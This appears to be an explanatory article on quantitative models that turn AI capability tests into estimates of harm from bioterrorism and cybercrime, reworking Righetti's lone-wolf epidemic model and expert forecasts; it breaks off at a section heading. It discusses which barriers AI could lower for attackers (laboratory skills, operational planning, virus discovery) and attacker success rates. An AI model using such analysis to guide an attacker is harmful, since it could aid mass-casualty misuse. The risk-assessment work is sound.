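# Quantitative models of how AI capabilities translate into harm from biological and cyber misuse, 2024 to 2026

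## What does it mean to attach an amount of harm to an AI capability?

Quantitative models of AI misuse estimate how many people could die, or how much money victims could lose, in a year because attackers have help from an AI system. They start from what the system can do in a test, such as how many hacking exercises it solves, and add estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage a success would do. The published models, most of which date from 2025 and 2026, cover the deliberate spread of disease and attacks on computer systems, including cybercrime. The approach comes from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers estimate the frequency of accidents too rare to count and regulators set numerical limits.

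Safety standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. An AI system's skill at biology or programming is a possible source of risk. To estimate how much risk that skill creates, a modeller also has to account for the people who might use it, the defences they would meet and the damage they could do.

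### Capability tests and "if-then" policies

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method. Several cyber risk models use the benchmark Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag problems, puzzles that hackers solve in competitions. Researchers also run trials in which some people attempt a task with AI help and others without it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note that these trials give fuller evidence but cost more, and their results soon go out of date as new models appear, whereas benchmarks are cheap to run on each new model.

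Developers act on these tests through "if-then" policies, under which a company adds certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. The ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for instance, places a model at the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry document, describes thresholds as predefined points at which a model's potential risks call for deeper inspection and sometimes for stronger safeguards. A 2025 count by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

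*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) argues that measuring only an AI's abilities cannot show how much a safeguard reduces risk, or whether that reduction is enough. It adds that testing one ability in isolation leaves out how abilities combine, who would use them and against which targets.

Suppose AI help raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The extra percentage point adds an average of $10 million in damage a year if attackers make a thousand attempts, and $10,000 if they make one. A test of the AI system would give the same score in both cases.

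The gap is just as wide in biology. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti (2025)), Luca Righetti of the research institute GovAI asks how much more likely a major epidemic would become if an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus. A study that found this increase could not answer the question, because the answer also depends on how many of those graduates would want to cause an epidemic, whether the police would stop them and whether the virus would spread.

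### The formula

Nearly all the models use some version of one formula:

expected harm per year = number of attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success

Expected harm is an average, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This average resembles the harm in an ordinary year for frequent crimes, but not for rare disasters. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die.

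A modeller runs the formula twice. The first run gives the baseline risk, the harm per year if attackers had no meaningful help from AI. The second uses the attempts, success rate and damage that the modeller thinks likely with AI. Uplift is the increase that AI brings to any of these factors, and the difference between the two results is the uplift expressed as harm. Here is an invented case:

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
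|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| AI adds attempts only | 1,500 | 2% | $1 million | $30 million |
| AI improves success only | 1,000 | 3% | $1 million | $30 million |
| AI does both | 1,500 | 3% | $1 million | $45 million |

AI adds $25 million of harm in the last row. The extra attempts and the higher success rate would each add $10 million on their own. The remaining $5 million comes from the two together, because the 500 new attempts also succeed at the higher rate. A claim that "half the uplift comes from more attackers" therefore depends on how one chooses to divide this shared part. Attempts and success rate each grew by half, so total harm is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the original. Harm per success stayed the same here, but AI could raise it too, for instance by helping criminals reach richer victims. If it also grew by half, the total would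 reach $67.5 million.

Modellers often split the factors further. The number of attempts is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, so 1,000 attempts might be 200 attackers with five tries each. The probability of success usually comes from an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. If an attack has three steps with chances of 50%, 20% and 20%, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked, the chance of completing it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. An AI system that raised the second step to 30% would raise the chance of completing the attack to 3%. One that made the first step certain would raise it to 4%, and further improvement at that step would add nothing. A very high test score on a step that attackers already find easy may therefore imply very little extra harm.

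The result also depends on whether the developer keeps the model in-house, offers it to vetted customers, sells it to the public or publishes it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier, which is 1 for a public service and higher or lower for other arrangements.

Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives the true average number of successful attacks only if the two are uncorrelated, and easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. If the first and last rows of the table are equally likely, for example, the average harm is $32.5 million, but multiplying the average factors (1,250 attempts, 2.5%, $1 million) gives $31.25 million. The error is small in this case and grows with the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper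 that they leave out this correlation.

### Where the numbers come from

For ordinary cybercrime, modellers can draw much of the baseline from crime surveys, incident reports and records of past cases. They have little comparable data on attacks with AI help, and for some biological scenarios they have no past cases to draw on. So they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking experts to estimate probabilities and quantities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) defend applying it to AI in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, and point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants.

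The usual form is a Delphi study. Each expert first answers alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. The group then discusses its disagreements, the experts estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Some studies add superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They may know less virology than the experts but tend to have more practice with small probabilities.

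The resulting estimates are still judgements. Two specialists can use similar models and reach very different answers, as Righetti notes Matthew Bunn (2006) and John Mueller (2009) did on nuclear terrorism. The argument for writing down numbers anyway is that readers can see which factor the specialists disagree about. If one expert expects a "significant" increase and another a "moderate" one, readers can't tell whether they disagree.

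### Ranges, medians and means

Since every factor is uncertain, the modellers give each one a range instead of a single value, then use Monte Carlo simulation to work out what the ranges imply for the total. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies them together. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the results form a distribution. Modellers commonly report the middle of this distribution and a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

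The middle can mean the median, which half the results exceed, or the mean, which is the ordinary average. The two differ widely in this literature. Suppose that in the case without AI there are still 1,000 attempts, but the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5%, 2% or 8%, and the harm per success is equally likely to be $250,000, $1 million or $4 million. Of the nine equally likely combinations, one gives $1.25 million, two give $5 million, three give $20 million, two give $80 million and one gives $320 million. The median is $20 million, as before. The mean is about $61 million, three times as high, and the worst combination accounts for more than half of it.

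This happens whenever uncertain factors are multiplied. A downward error can remove at most the original $20 million, while a fourfold upward error adds $60 million, and several upward errors compound. Estimates of rare catastrophes are even more skewed. Righetti's baseline for deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers has a central estimate of 2,000 a year and a 90% interval from 146 to 35,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal (meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve), an interval that wide puts the mean at roughly four times the median.

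Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the purpose. A government weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it would save on average needs the mean. Unlike medians, means can also be added across scenarios. But the mean depends heavily on the extreme upper end of the distribution, where the evidence is thinnest. The median is less sensitive to assumptions about the worst case, but a reader who mistakes it for the expected harm will underestimate the risk.

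Even a wide interval can be too narrow, because it covers only what the experts are unsure of inside the model and leaves out attacks that nobody thought to include. Murray and colleagues also warn that their experts state uncertainty about the average value of each factor, not the full spread of individual events. They advise modelling extreme events separately, because the method probably understates total losses when a few enormous events dominate them.

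### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

If a risk model expresses risk as an amount, a company or government can set a limit in the same units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, discusses such limits and distinguishes three kinds of threshold. Much of the later modelling work refers to it. A compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and a capability threshold concerns what the AI model can do. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for instance that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

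Other industries already work with such limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to what people want to limit. A capability threshold also depends on a judgement about acceptable harm, but an unstated one, so outsiders cannot check whether a company applies the same standard to biology as to cybercrime. A common unit also helps in deciding where safety work would do the most good. Koessler and colleagues argue that modellers should count the added risk in absolute terms, since the same percentage increase means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks. In the toy example,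 AI more than doubles the harm but adds only $25 million. Anterola and colleagues put worldwide cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, based on an early 2026 estimate, so a rise of just 1% would add $5 billion.

But the risk is hard to measure. An aircraft manufacturer has records of component failures over many years of flying, while nobody has a comparable record of epidemics or blackouts that attackers caused with an AI system's help, and the systems change faster than anyone could collect one. Participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris raised the same concern, according to a post on the OECD's AI policy site that is also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company that may release a product only if its own estimate falls below a threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the inputs are so uncertain that it could do so without stating anything plainly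 false.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Risk estimates would inform those decisions but not determine them. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the underlying limits, and they expect risk thresholds to play a more direct part if the estimates become more reliable.

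The toy figures illustrate the second step. Suppose a regulator accepts at most $10 million of added harm a year on top of the $20 million baseline. If attempts stay at 1,000 and harm per success at $1 million, the success rate may rise to 3%. Experts then have to judge what test performance would correspond to a 3% success rate, and that performance becomes the capability threshold. But if the modeller also expects AI to raise attempts to 1,500, harm reaches the $30 million limit at the old success rate of 2%, which leaves no room for any improvement in attackers' skill. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which no test of the AI system can measure.

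An error in a risk model carries over into any capability threshold based on it, so estimates too weak to decide a release may also be too weak to set the thresholds that decide it. But experts can set a threshold months before a product depends on it, which gives outsiders time to check the reasoning, and an order-of-magnitude estimate may be enough to show that a proposed threshold is far too lax. Modellers have so far kept to the modest role. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyber models for decisions, and Anterola and colleagues place their calculation at the second of the three steps.

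### The main models by date

- March 2025: Murray, Papadatos and colleagues publish a pilot method for turning scores on Cybench into risk estimates with the help of experts.
- July 2025: Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collect forecasts of biological risk from AI and of what safeguards could do about it.
- By October 2025: Righetti models epidemics that lone attackers start, and John Halstead and Righetti do the same for AI-enabled computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves.
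- December 2025: SaferAI publishes its six-step general method and, in a companion paper, nine models of cyberattacks.
- Early 2026: Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimate the yearly worldwide cost of cybercrime, a baseline for later models.
- July 2026: Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to look for thresholds that could apply to every developer.

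## How much could AI raise the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic?

Righetti applies the formula to one scenario, which he calls "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". He defines a lone wolf as a person, or a group of up to five, who wants to cause harm and takes no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. These definitions exclude state weapons programmes, larger groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and agents such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person.

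He chose lone attackers because they are the least likely to succeed today, so AI has the most room to make a difference. He chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill more than 100,000 people. The scenario covers only one route to harm, so he treats the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system of a given ability. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so he has to estimate the baseline risk by combining estimates of its components.

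### Three capabilities and a trial

Righetti used the literature and interviews with specialists in virology, biosafety and national security to identify three barriers that currently make such attacks unlikely. He names a possible AI capability for each. "Virus Discovery" would identify a virus able to cause an epidemic, an "AI Lab Coach" would teach laboratory skills, and an "AI Ops Coach" would help with planning and avoiding detection. Many of the specialists thought no single barrier stops every attempt, so he studies the capabilities in combination. One scenario has both coaches, and a more severe one adds Virus Discovery.

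Righetti defines a threshold for each capability as a test result. For the Lab Coach, he describes a randomised trial in which 100 people with STEM degrees spend three months trying to make a virus about as complex as influenza, with a cash reward for success. One group may use the internet and AI models roughly as good as the best of 2023. The other may also use the best current models, in versions that do not refuse dangerous questions. The AI crosses the threshold if the second group's success rate is 10 percentage points higher, for example 11% instead of 1%. For the other two capabilities, panels appointed by the US national security community would judge the output. For example, plans drawn up with AI help would have to score 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

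With 50 people in each group, success rates of 11% with AI and 1% without mean five or six successes against one or none. Luck could produce a gap that large. If AI made no difference and five people succeeded, all five would be in the same group about 6% of the time. Righetti assumes that another team could replicate the finding, and a trial this small would need replication.

### The six parameters

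The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the means to try, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, the share who would want to, the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates most of these quantities separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and everyone else.

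| Parameter | Baseline (PhDs / STEM graduates / others) | With both AI coaches |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | same |
| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.05% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Operational success | 65% / 26% / 26% | same |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after release | 20% | same |
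| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | same |

The number of people with relevant training is the best-supported estimate. Righetti starts from US statistics showing about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 STEM bachelor's degrees a year. He adds up the working-age graduates, discounting for smaller classes in earlier decades and for faded skills. He then keeps only those who could afford the equipment and scales the totals up to the world. The result has over a hundred times as many STEM graduates as PhDs, so an AI system that helps novices could help far more people than one that helps only PhDs.

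Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus if nobody interfered. Some of the specialists thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. A 2024 panel of 12 experts put highly skilled individuals at 55% to 75% and novices at 0% to 5%. Answers to the larger survey by Williams and colleagues imply about 11% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. As a check, Righetti used error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, to estimate 13% for experts and 0.02% for novices. His final estimates of 20% and 1% are compromises, with ranges of 5% to 50% and 0.1% to 4%.

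These shares depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in at least a month, 32% would last three months and 8% a year. He based the estimate on case studies of terrorist plots and on the survey, then checked it against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. By the survey's figures, nearly two thirds of the successes among STEM graduates would come from people who kept trying for at least a year.

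Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory, including not getting caught. One database records 581 attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts. Righetti also uses the success rates of heists and of plots to kill US presidents as upper and lower bounds. He estimates that about 20% of novices in general would succeed at this stage, then adjusts upwards because anyone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably unusually capable.

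Intent is the share of capable people who would, in a given year, spend at least a month trying to cause an epidemic. Nobody has good data on this, so Righetti compares it with recorded attempts to obtain biological agents (about 0.01 per million people a year), with plots to assassinate US presidents (0.1 by his count), and with how often people who hold extreme beliefs act on them. He gives PhDs a higher rate because they know more about the option and are more likely to succeed. He also cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

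He estimates the chance that a release causes an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: 40% that at least one known virus design would spread well enough, 50% that the attacker picks such a design, and 80% that it then starts an epidemic. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He uses three studies of natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

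### What changes with AI

In the right-hand column, only the rise from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates comes from the trial result. Righetti chose the other changes himself. He doubles the PhDs' laboratory success because a system that helps novices would probably help experts somewhat. He doubles the intent of the other two groups because people who expect to succeed are more willing to try. He also raises laboratory success among people with no science degree twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%, but the note that explains his other changes gives no reason for this one.

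Righetti keeps the operational success rate the same, although the scenario includes the Ops Coach. He reasons that when 11% of graduates can do the laboratory work instead of 1%, those who succeed are less exceptional, so a smaller share of them would manage the rest on their own. He assumes that the AI's operational help roughly makes up for this. An AI system that passed only the laboratory trial would therefore add less risk than the scenario estimates.

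The 10-point gain may be an overestimate. Everyone in the trial stays for three months, but Righetti estimates that only a third of real attackers would last that long. A 10-point gain for a third of attackers averages about 3 points across all of them. The true average could be higher, because people who kept going for a year might gain more than 10 points, but the trial is too short to measure that.

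### The results, reworked

Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations and reports these central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Baseline | Both coaches | Both coaches and Virus Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.6%) |
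| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

The summary rounds 1.05% to 1.0% and the last figure to 50,000. At $8.75 million per death, a value based on US government guidance, the coaches' 12,000 extra deaths a year come to about $100 billion, which Righetti considers enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

GovAI's web page for Righetti's report gives different figures: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and $120 billion. The figures here come from the PDF, which contains the full calculation.

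The figures in the PDF's summary table don't produce its totals. One row gives the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped" as 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other groups. Read that way, the table implies 278,000 capable people at baseline, about three times the 89,000 it reports. The chapter on that parameter lists nearly the same figures as success rates, so the summary's label is reversed. Treating 67% and 33% as success rates lowers the total to 152,000, which is still well above 89,000.

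The parameter chapter also has more exact values. Operational success is 65% for PhDs and 26% for the others, and laboratory success for people without a science degree is 0.05%, where the summary has 0.1%. (The chapter's prose argues for 50% operational success among novices, but that would give about 170,000 capable people, so the simulation evidently used something nearer the 26% in its table.) With these values the calculation comes out close to Righetti's:

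| Group | Able, baseline | Attacks a year, baseline | Able, with AI | Attacks a year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 19,500 | 0.0059 | 39,000 | 0.0117 |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 26,000 | 0.0003 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 97,500 | 0.0077 | 1,131,000 | 0.0564 |

An attack here means making a virus and releasing it. If 20% of attacks lead to an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% at baseline and 1.1% with AI. These figures differ slightly from the published totals, as expected, because the median of a simulated sum rarely equals the sum of the central values.

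At baseline, PhDs make up a fifth of the capable people but account for three quarters of the risk, because their assumed intent is ten times higher. With AI, STEM graduates account for about 60% of the risk. The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase in the yearly chance from 0.15% to 1.1%. If laboratory success among STEM graduates rises to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance is 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's further assumptions about PhDs, novices and intent.

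### Why 0.15% of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Multiplying the baseline chance by the mean of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the 2,000 that Righetti reports. Righetti's figure is the median of the simulated results, while the 2.5 million is the mean of a very skewed range. If that range is lognormal, its median is about 1 million deaths, which gives 1,500 a year, below the reported figure.

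Righetti's results are medians, although he calls them expected deaths. If the results are lognormal too, the means would be about four times as high, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 57,000 with both coaches. AI would then add close to 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, and at the same value per death the cost would be over $400 billion.

This larger figure depends on the extreme upper end of the range. Righetti's instructions to reviewers include an example in which a lognormal curve with no upper limit roughly doubled the average number of deaths. But even half the extra deaths would be twice as many as the report's headline implies, so the 12,000 is not a suitable figure to compare with a limit on expected harm.

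### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five superforecasters checked the estimates in March and April 2025. Righetti chose the specialists partly because their published views differed. All eleven were asked to spend about five hours on the task and read a draft of his reasoning first. They gave a range for each parameter, saw the result the model calculated from them, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. Righetti circulated a summary of everyone's reasoning, and they could revise their answers.

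The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% (90% range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) with AI. Their median estimate of yearly deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). They agreed with Righetti about the baseline but thought AI would add about half as many deaths, 6,000 instead of 12,000. The six specialists expected a smaller increase in deaths, from a median of 5,000 to 7,000, although they thought the chance of an epidemic would triple.

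The reviewers had read Righetti's numbers before giving their own, so the agreement on the baseline is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent. Righetti acknowledges that he gave up some independence to get better-informed answers. The reviewers also disagreed considerably, which the medians don't show. For several parameters, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's. The spread of answers grew with each step, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to a factor of a thousand for deaths.

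Their comments partly explain this. Several thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism because they tend to be better off, while two thought the opposite. One declined to raise their estimate of intent in the AI scenario because doing so seemed too speculative, and two others made the same point. Another did not believe AI could solve the technical problems for someone working alone.

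### Testing intent

Each group's risk is proportional to its rate of intent, so if all three rates are off by a factor of ten, the result is too. In Righetti's sensitivity tests, raising laboratory success among STEM graduates to 10% leaves total deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their rate of intent to one per million leaves the total below 33,000. Doing both raises it above 100,000.

The report's two estimates of intent differ by a factor of about thirty. The main text uses 0.03 per million STEM graduates each year, or one person in 33 million. An appendix based on similar evidence gives one in a billion for a given person, with a 90% range of one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main text's value is above that range.

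An error in the comparison with assassination plots may explain part of the gap. The appendix counts 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, in a country with an average of about 175 million adults, and calculates a rate of one plot per 400 million people each year, or about 0.0025 per million. The main text instead divides all 32 plots by 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person for one year), which gives 0.1 per million. But 400 million person-years is only about two years of US history, so the main text's rate is around thirty times too high.

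The table below reworks the yearly chance of an epidemic under different assumptions, using the central values from the parameter chapter.

| Assumption | Baseline | With both coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central values | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| AI does not change intent | 0.15% | 0.68% |
| Intent of one in a billion for everyone but PhDs, doubled by AI | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| PhDs have the same baseline intent as STEM graduates | 0.05% | 0.92% |
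| Epidemic half as likely unless the attacker has a PhD | 0.14% | 0.68% |

With the appendix's figure, AI adds about a sixth as much risk as in the main calculation, and most of that added risk comes from PhDs. Whether PhDs are more dangerous than other graduates is disputed. If they are not, the baseline risk falls by two thirds while the risk with AI barely changes, so AI multiplies the risk by nineteen instead of seven.

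A rough comparison with past cases also suggests that the main text's rates are high. Applied to everyone in the three groups, whether capable or not, the rates imply that about 2.6 people a year spend at least a month trying to cause an epidemic, or around 80 over the past three decades. One database that Righetti uses records 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and few of those people wanted an epidemic.

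The true rate may be higher than the records show, because public databases miss plots that the police stopped quietly or that the plotters abandoned. Some specialists told Righetti that the number of people in the US who intend to use the poison ricin is more than thirty times the number of public incidents. People who know they have the ability may also be more inclined to try than the general population. Intelligence agencies could probably narrow the range with private records, but outside researchers are unlikely to be able to.

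### Testing take-off and deaths

The 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic has a range of 10% to 40%, which would put the AI scenario between about 0.6% and 2.3% a year. That range is much narrower than the one for intent. But the evidence is harder to check, because Righetti relied heavily on private conversations and withheld details that might help an attacker. Respondents to the larger survey split into two camps on whether a suitable virus design already exists, and Righetti gave those answers little weight.

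That split affects how to read the 20%, because whether any known design would spread is the same for every attacker. If none would, the risk from known viruses is close to zero however many people AI helps. If at least one would, Righetti's other two guesses imply a 40% chance per release, and the AI scenario comes to about 2.3% a year. A range of 10% to 40% leaves out the case where no known design would spread. The average over both cases is still about 16%, so the expected harm hardly changes, but a government would want to know that much of the uncertainty comes from one question that virologists might be able to answer.

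Righetti also uses the same 20% for every group, though both the specialists and the superforecasters thought it should vary with the attacker's training. Halving it for people without a PhD lowers the estimate for the AI scenario to 0.68%, as the table shows, because AI mostly adds novices.

The last input, the number of deaths, is based on the assumption that a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one. Most of the averages that Righetti drew from earlier studies and the survey fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so much of the 2.5 million comes from a small chance of an enormous epidemic. An appendix cites one of the same studies for an average of only 300,000 deaths per epidemic. At a yearly chance of 1.05%, that would mean about 3,000 deaths a year, compared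 with 26,000 at 2.5 million.

The last two parameters also don't match. Righetti counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths as an epidemic when he estimates the chance of take-off, but his range for deaths starts at 100,000. The calculation would therefore overstate the deaths from an outbreak that killed 20,000 people before health authorities contained it. Righetti argues for the higher range on the grounds that attackers would avoid the mildest viruses, though he also notes that they might choose whatever is easiest to make.

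The Virus Discovery scenario raises the estimate mainly by assuming more deaths per epidemic. Righetti increases the average from 2.5 million to 10 million and the top of the range from 10 million to 100 million, but raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%. He gives less evidence for these changes than for the baseline values, and one reviewer pointed out that a vaccine might arrive sooner if scientists knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start. The specialists nevertheless estimated 68,000 deaths a year in this scenario, with a range of 3,000 to 1.1 million, compared with Righetti's 52,000.

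## What do biosecurity experts forecast, and what did a laboratory trial show?

Righetti multiplied six estimates to reach his total, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, asked people directly for the probability of the final event. In the survey that Williams and colleagues published in July 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached certain abilities. The question covers every kind of perpetrator, including the states and larger groups that Righetti's model leaves out.

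The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers from think tanks that work on biosecurity. Twenty-seven of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

### What the experts forecast

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
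|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5% means about one every 67 years. Since the question sets a minimum of 100,000 deaths, the two forecasts imply at least 300 and at least 1,500 expected deaths a year. The survey covered thirteen possible AI abilities, and the experts gave similar forecasts for several besides the troubleshooting test. Williams and colleagues describe the superforecasters' results as similar too, so the jump in forecast risk is not limited to biosecurity experts.

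The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, including whatever help they expected AI to give attackers by then, so it is not a baseline estimate of the risk without AI.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a nearly identical question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was again 0.3%. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

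In the table, the experts found a good test score more alarming than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza, although a test score is much further removed from harm. They may have taken the score as a sign that AI could help with many viruses, or that it could help trained scientists as well as novices. The gap may also be noise, since a few different answers can easily shift a median of 46.

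To estimate the effect of safeguards, Williams and colleagues asked the experts to assume two policies. The first would require AI companies to keep the parameters of their most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests. With both policies in force, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the rise above 0.3%.

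Neither policy is fully in force. Several companies publish open-weight models, and the new US policy on DNA screening covers only recipients of federal grants, according to *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, a page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation. The 0.4% is therefore what experts think governments and companies could achieve together.

### The test that AI had already passed

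The troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that went wrong, and 172 of the questions require interpreting an image. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one AI model's abilities, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score is therefore evidence of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

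The experts answered the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. Most expected AI to reach the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040. But in April 2025 FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five virologist teams on the test. METR (2026) adds that o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Williams and colleagues think AI had probably also met another of their conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

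So the condition for the 1.5% forecast came true at least five years earlier than the median respondent expected, and before the survey was published. That raises the question of whether 1.5% is now the experts' estimate of the risk.

For a single consistent forecaster, it would be. Her overall forecast has to be an average of her forecasts with and without the condition, weighted by how likely she thinks the condition is. If she gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the condition, she cannot have thought the condition more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. If the condition then comes true and she learns nothing else that matters, she should raise her forecast to 1.5%. (The rule does not strictly apply to medians, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people.)

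Forecasters have learnt other things since, though. Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel after August 2025, when SecureBio's results had been public for months. This second panel's median was 0.3%, but it should have been close to 1.5% if those results had persuaded forecasters that the risk was that high. The panel had a different mix of people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists), and some may not have known about the test result. The question was also slightly broader, counting outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage as well as those that kill 100,000 people, which should have raised the answers if anything.

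The 1.5% is therefore best understood as what experts in early 2025 thought they would believe if AI passed the test. They probably assumed that a model that could answer virologists' questions could also help an untrained person in a laboratory, an assumption that a trial tested in the summer of 2025.

### The Active Site trial

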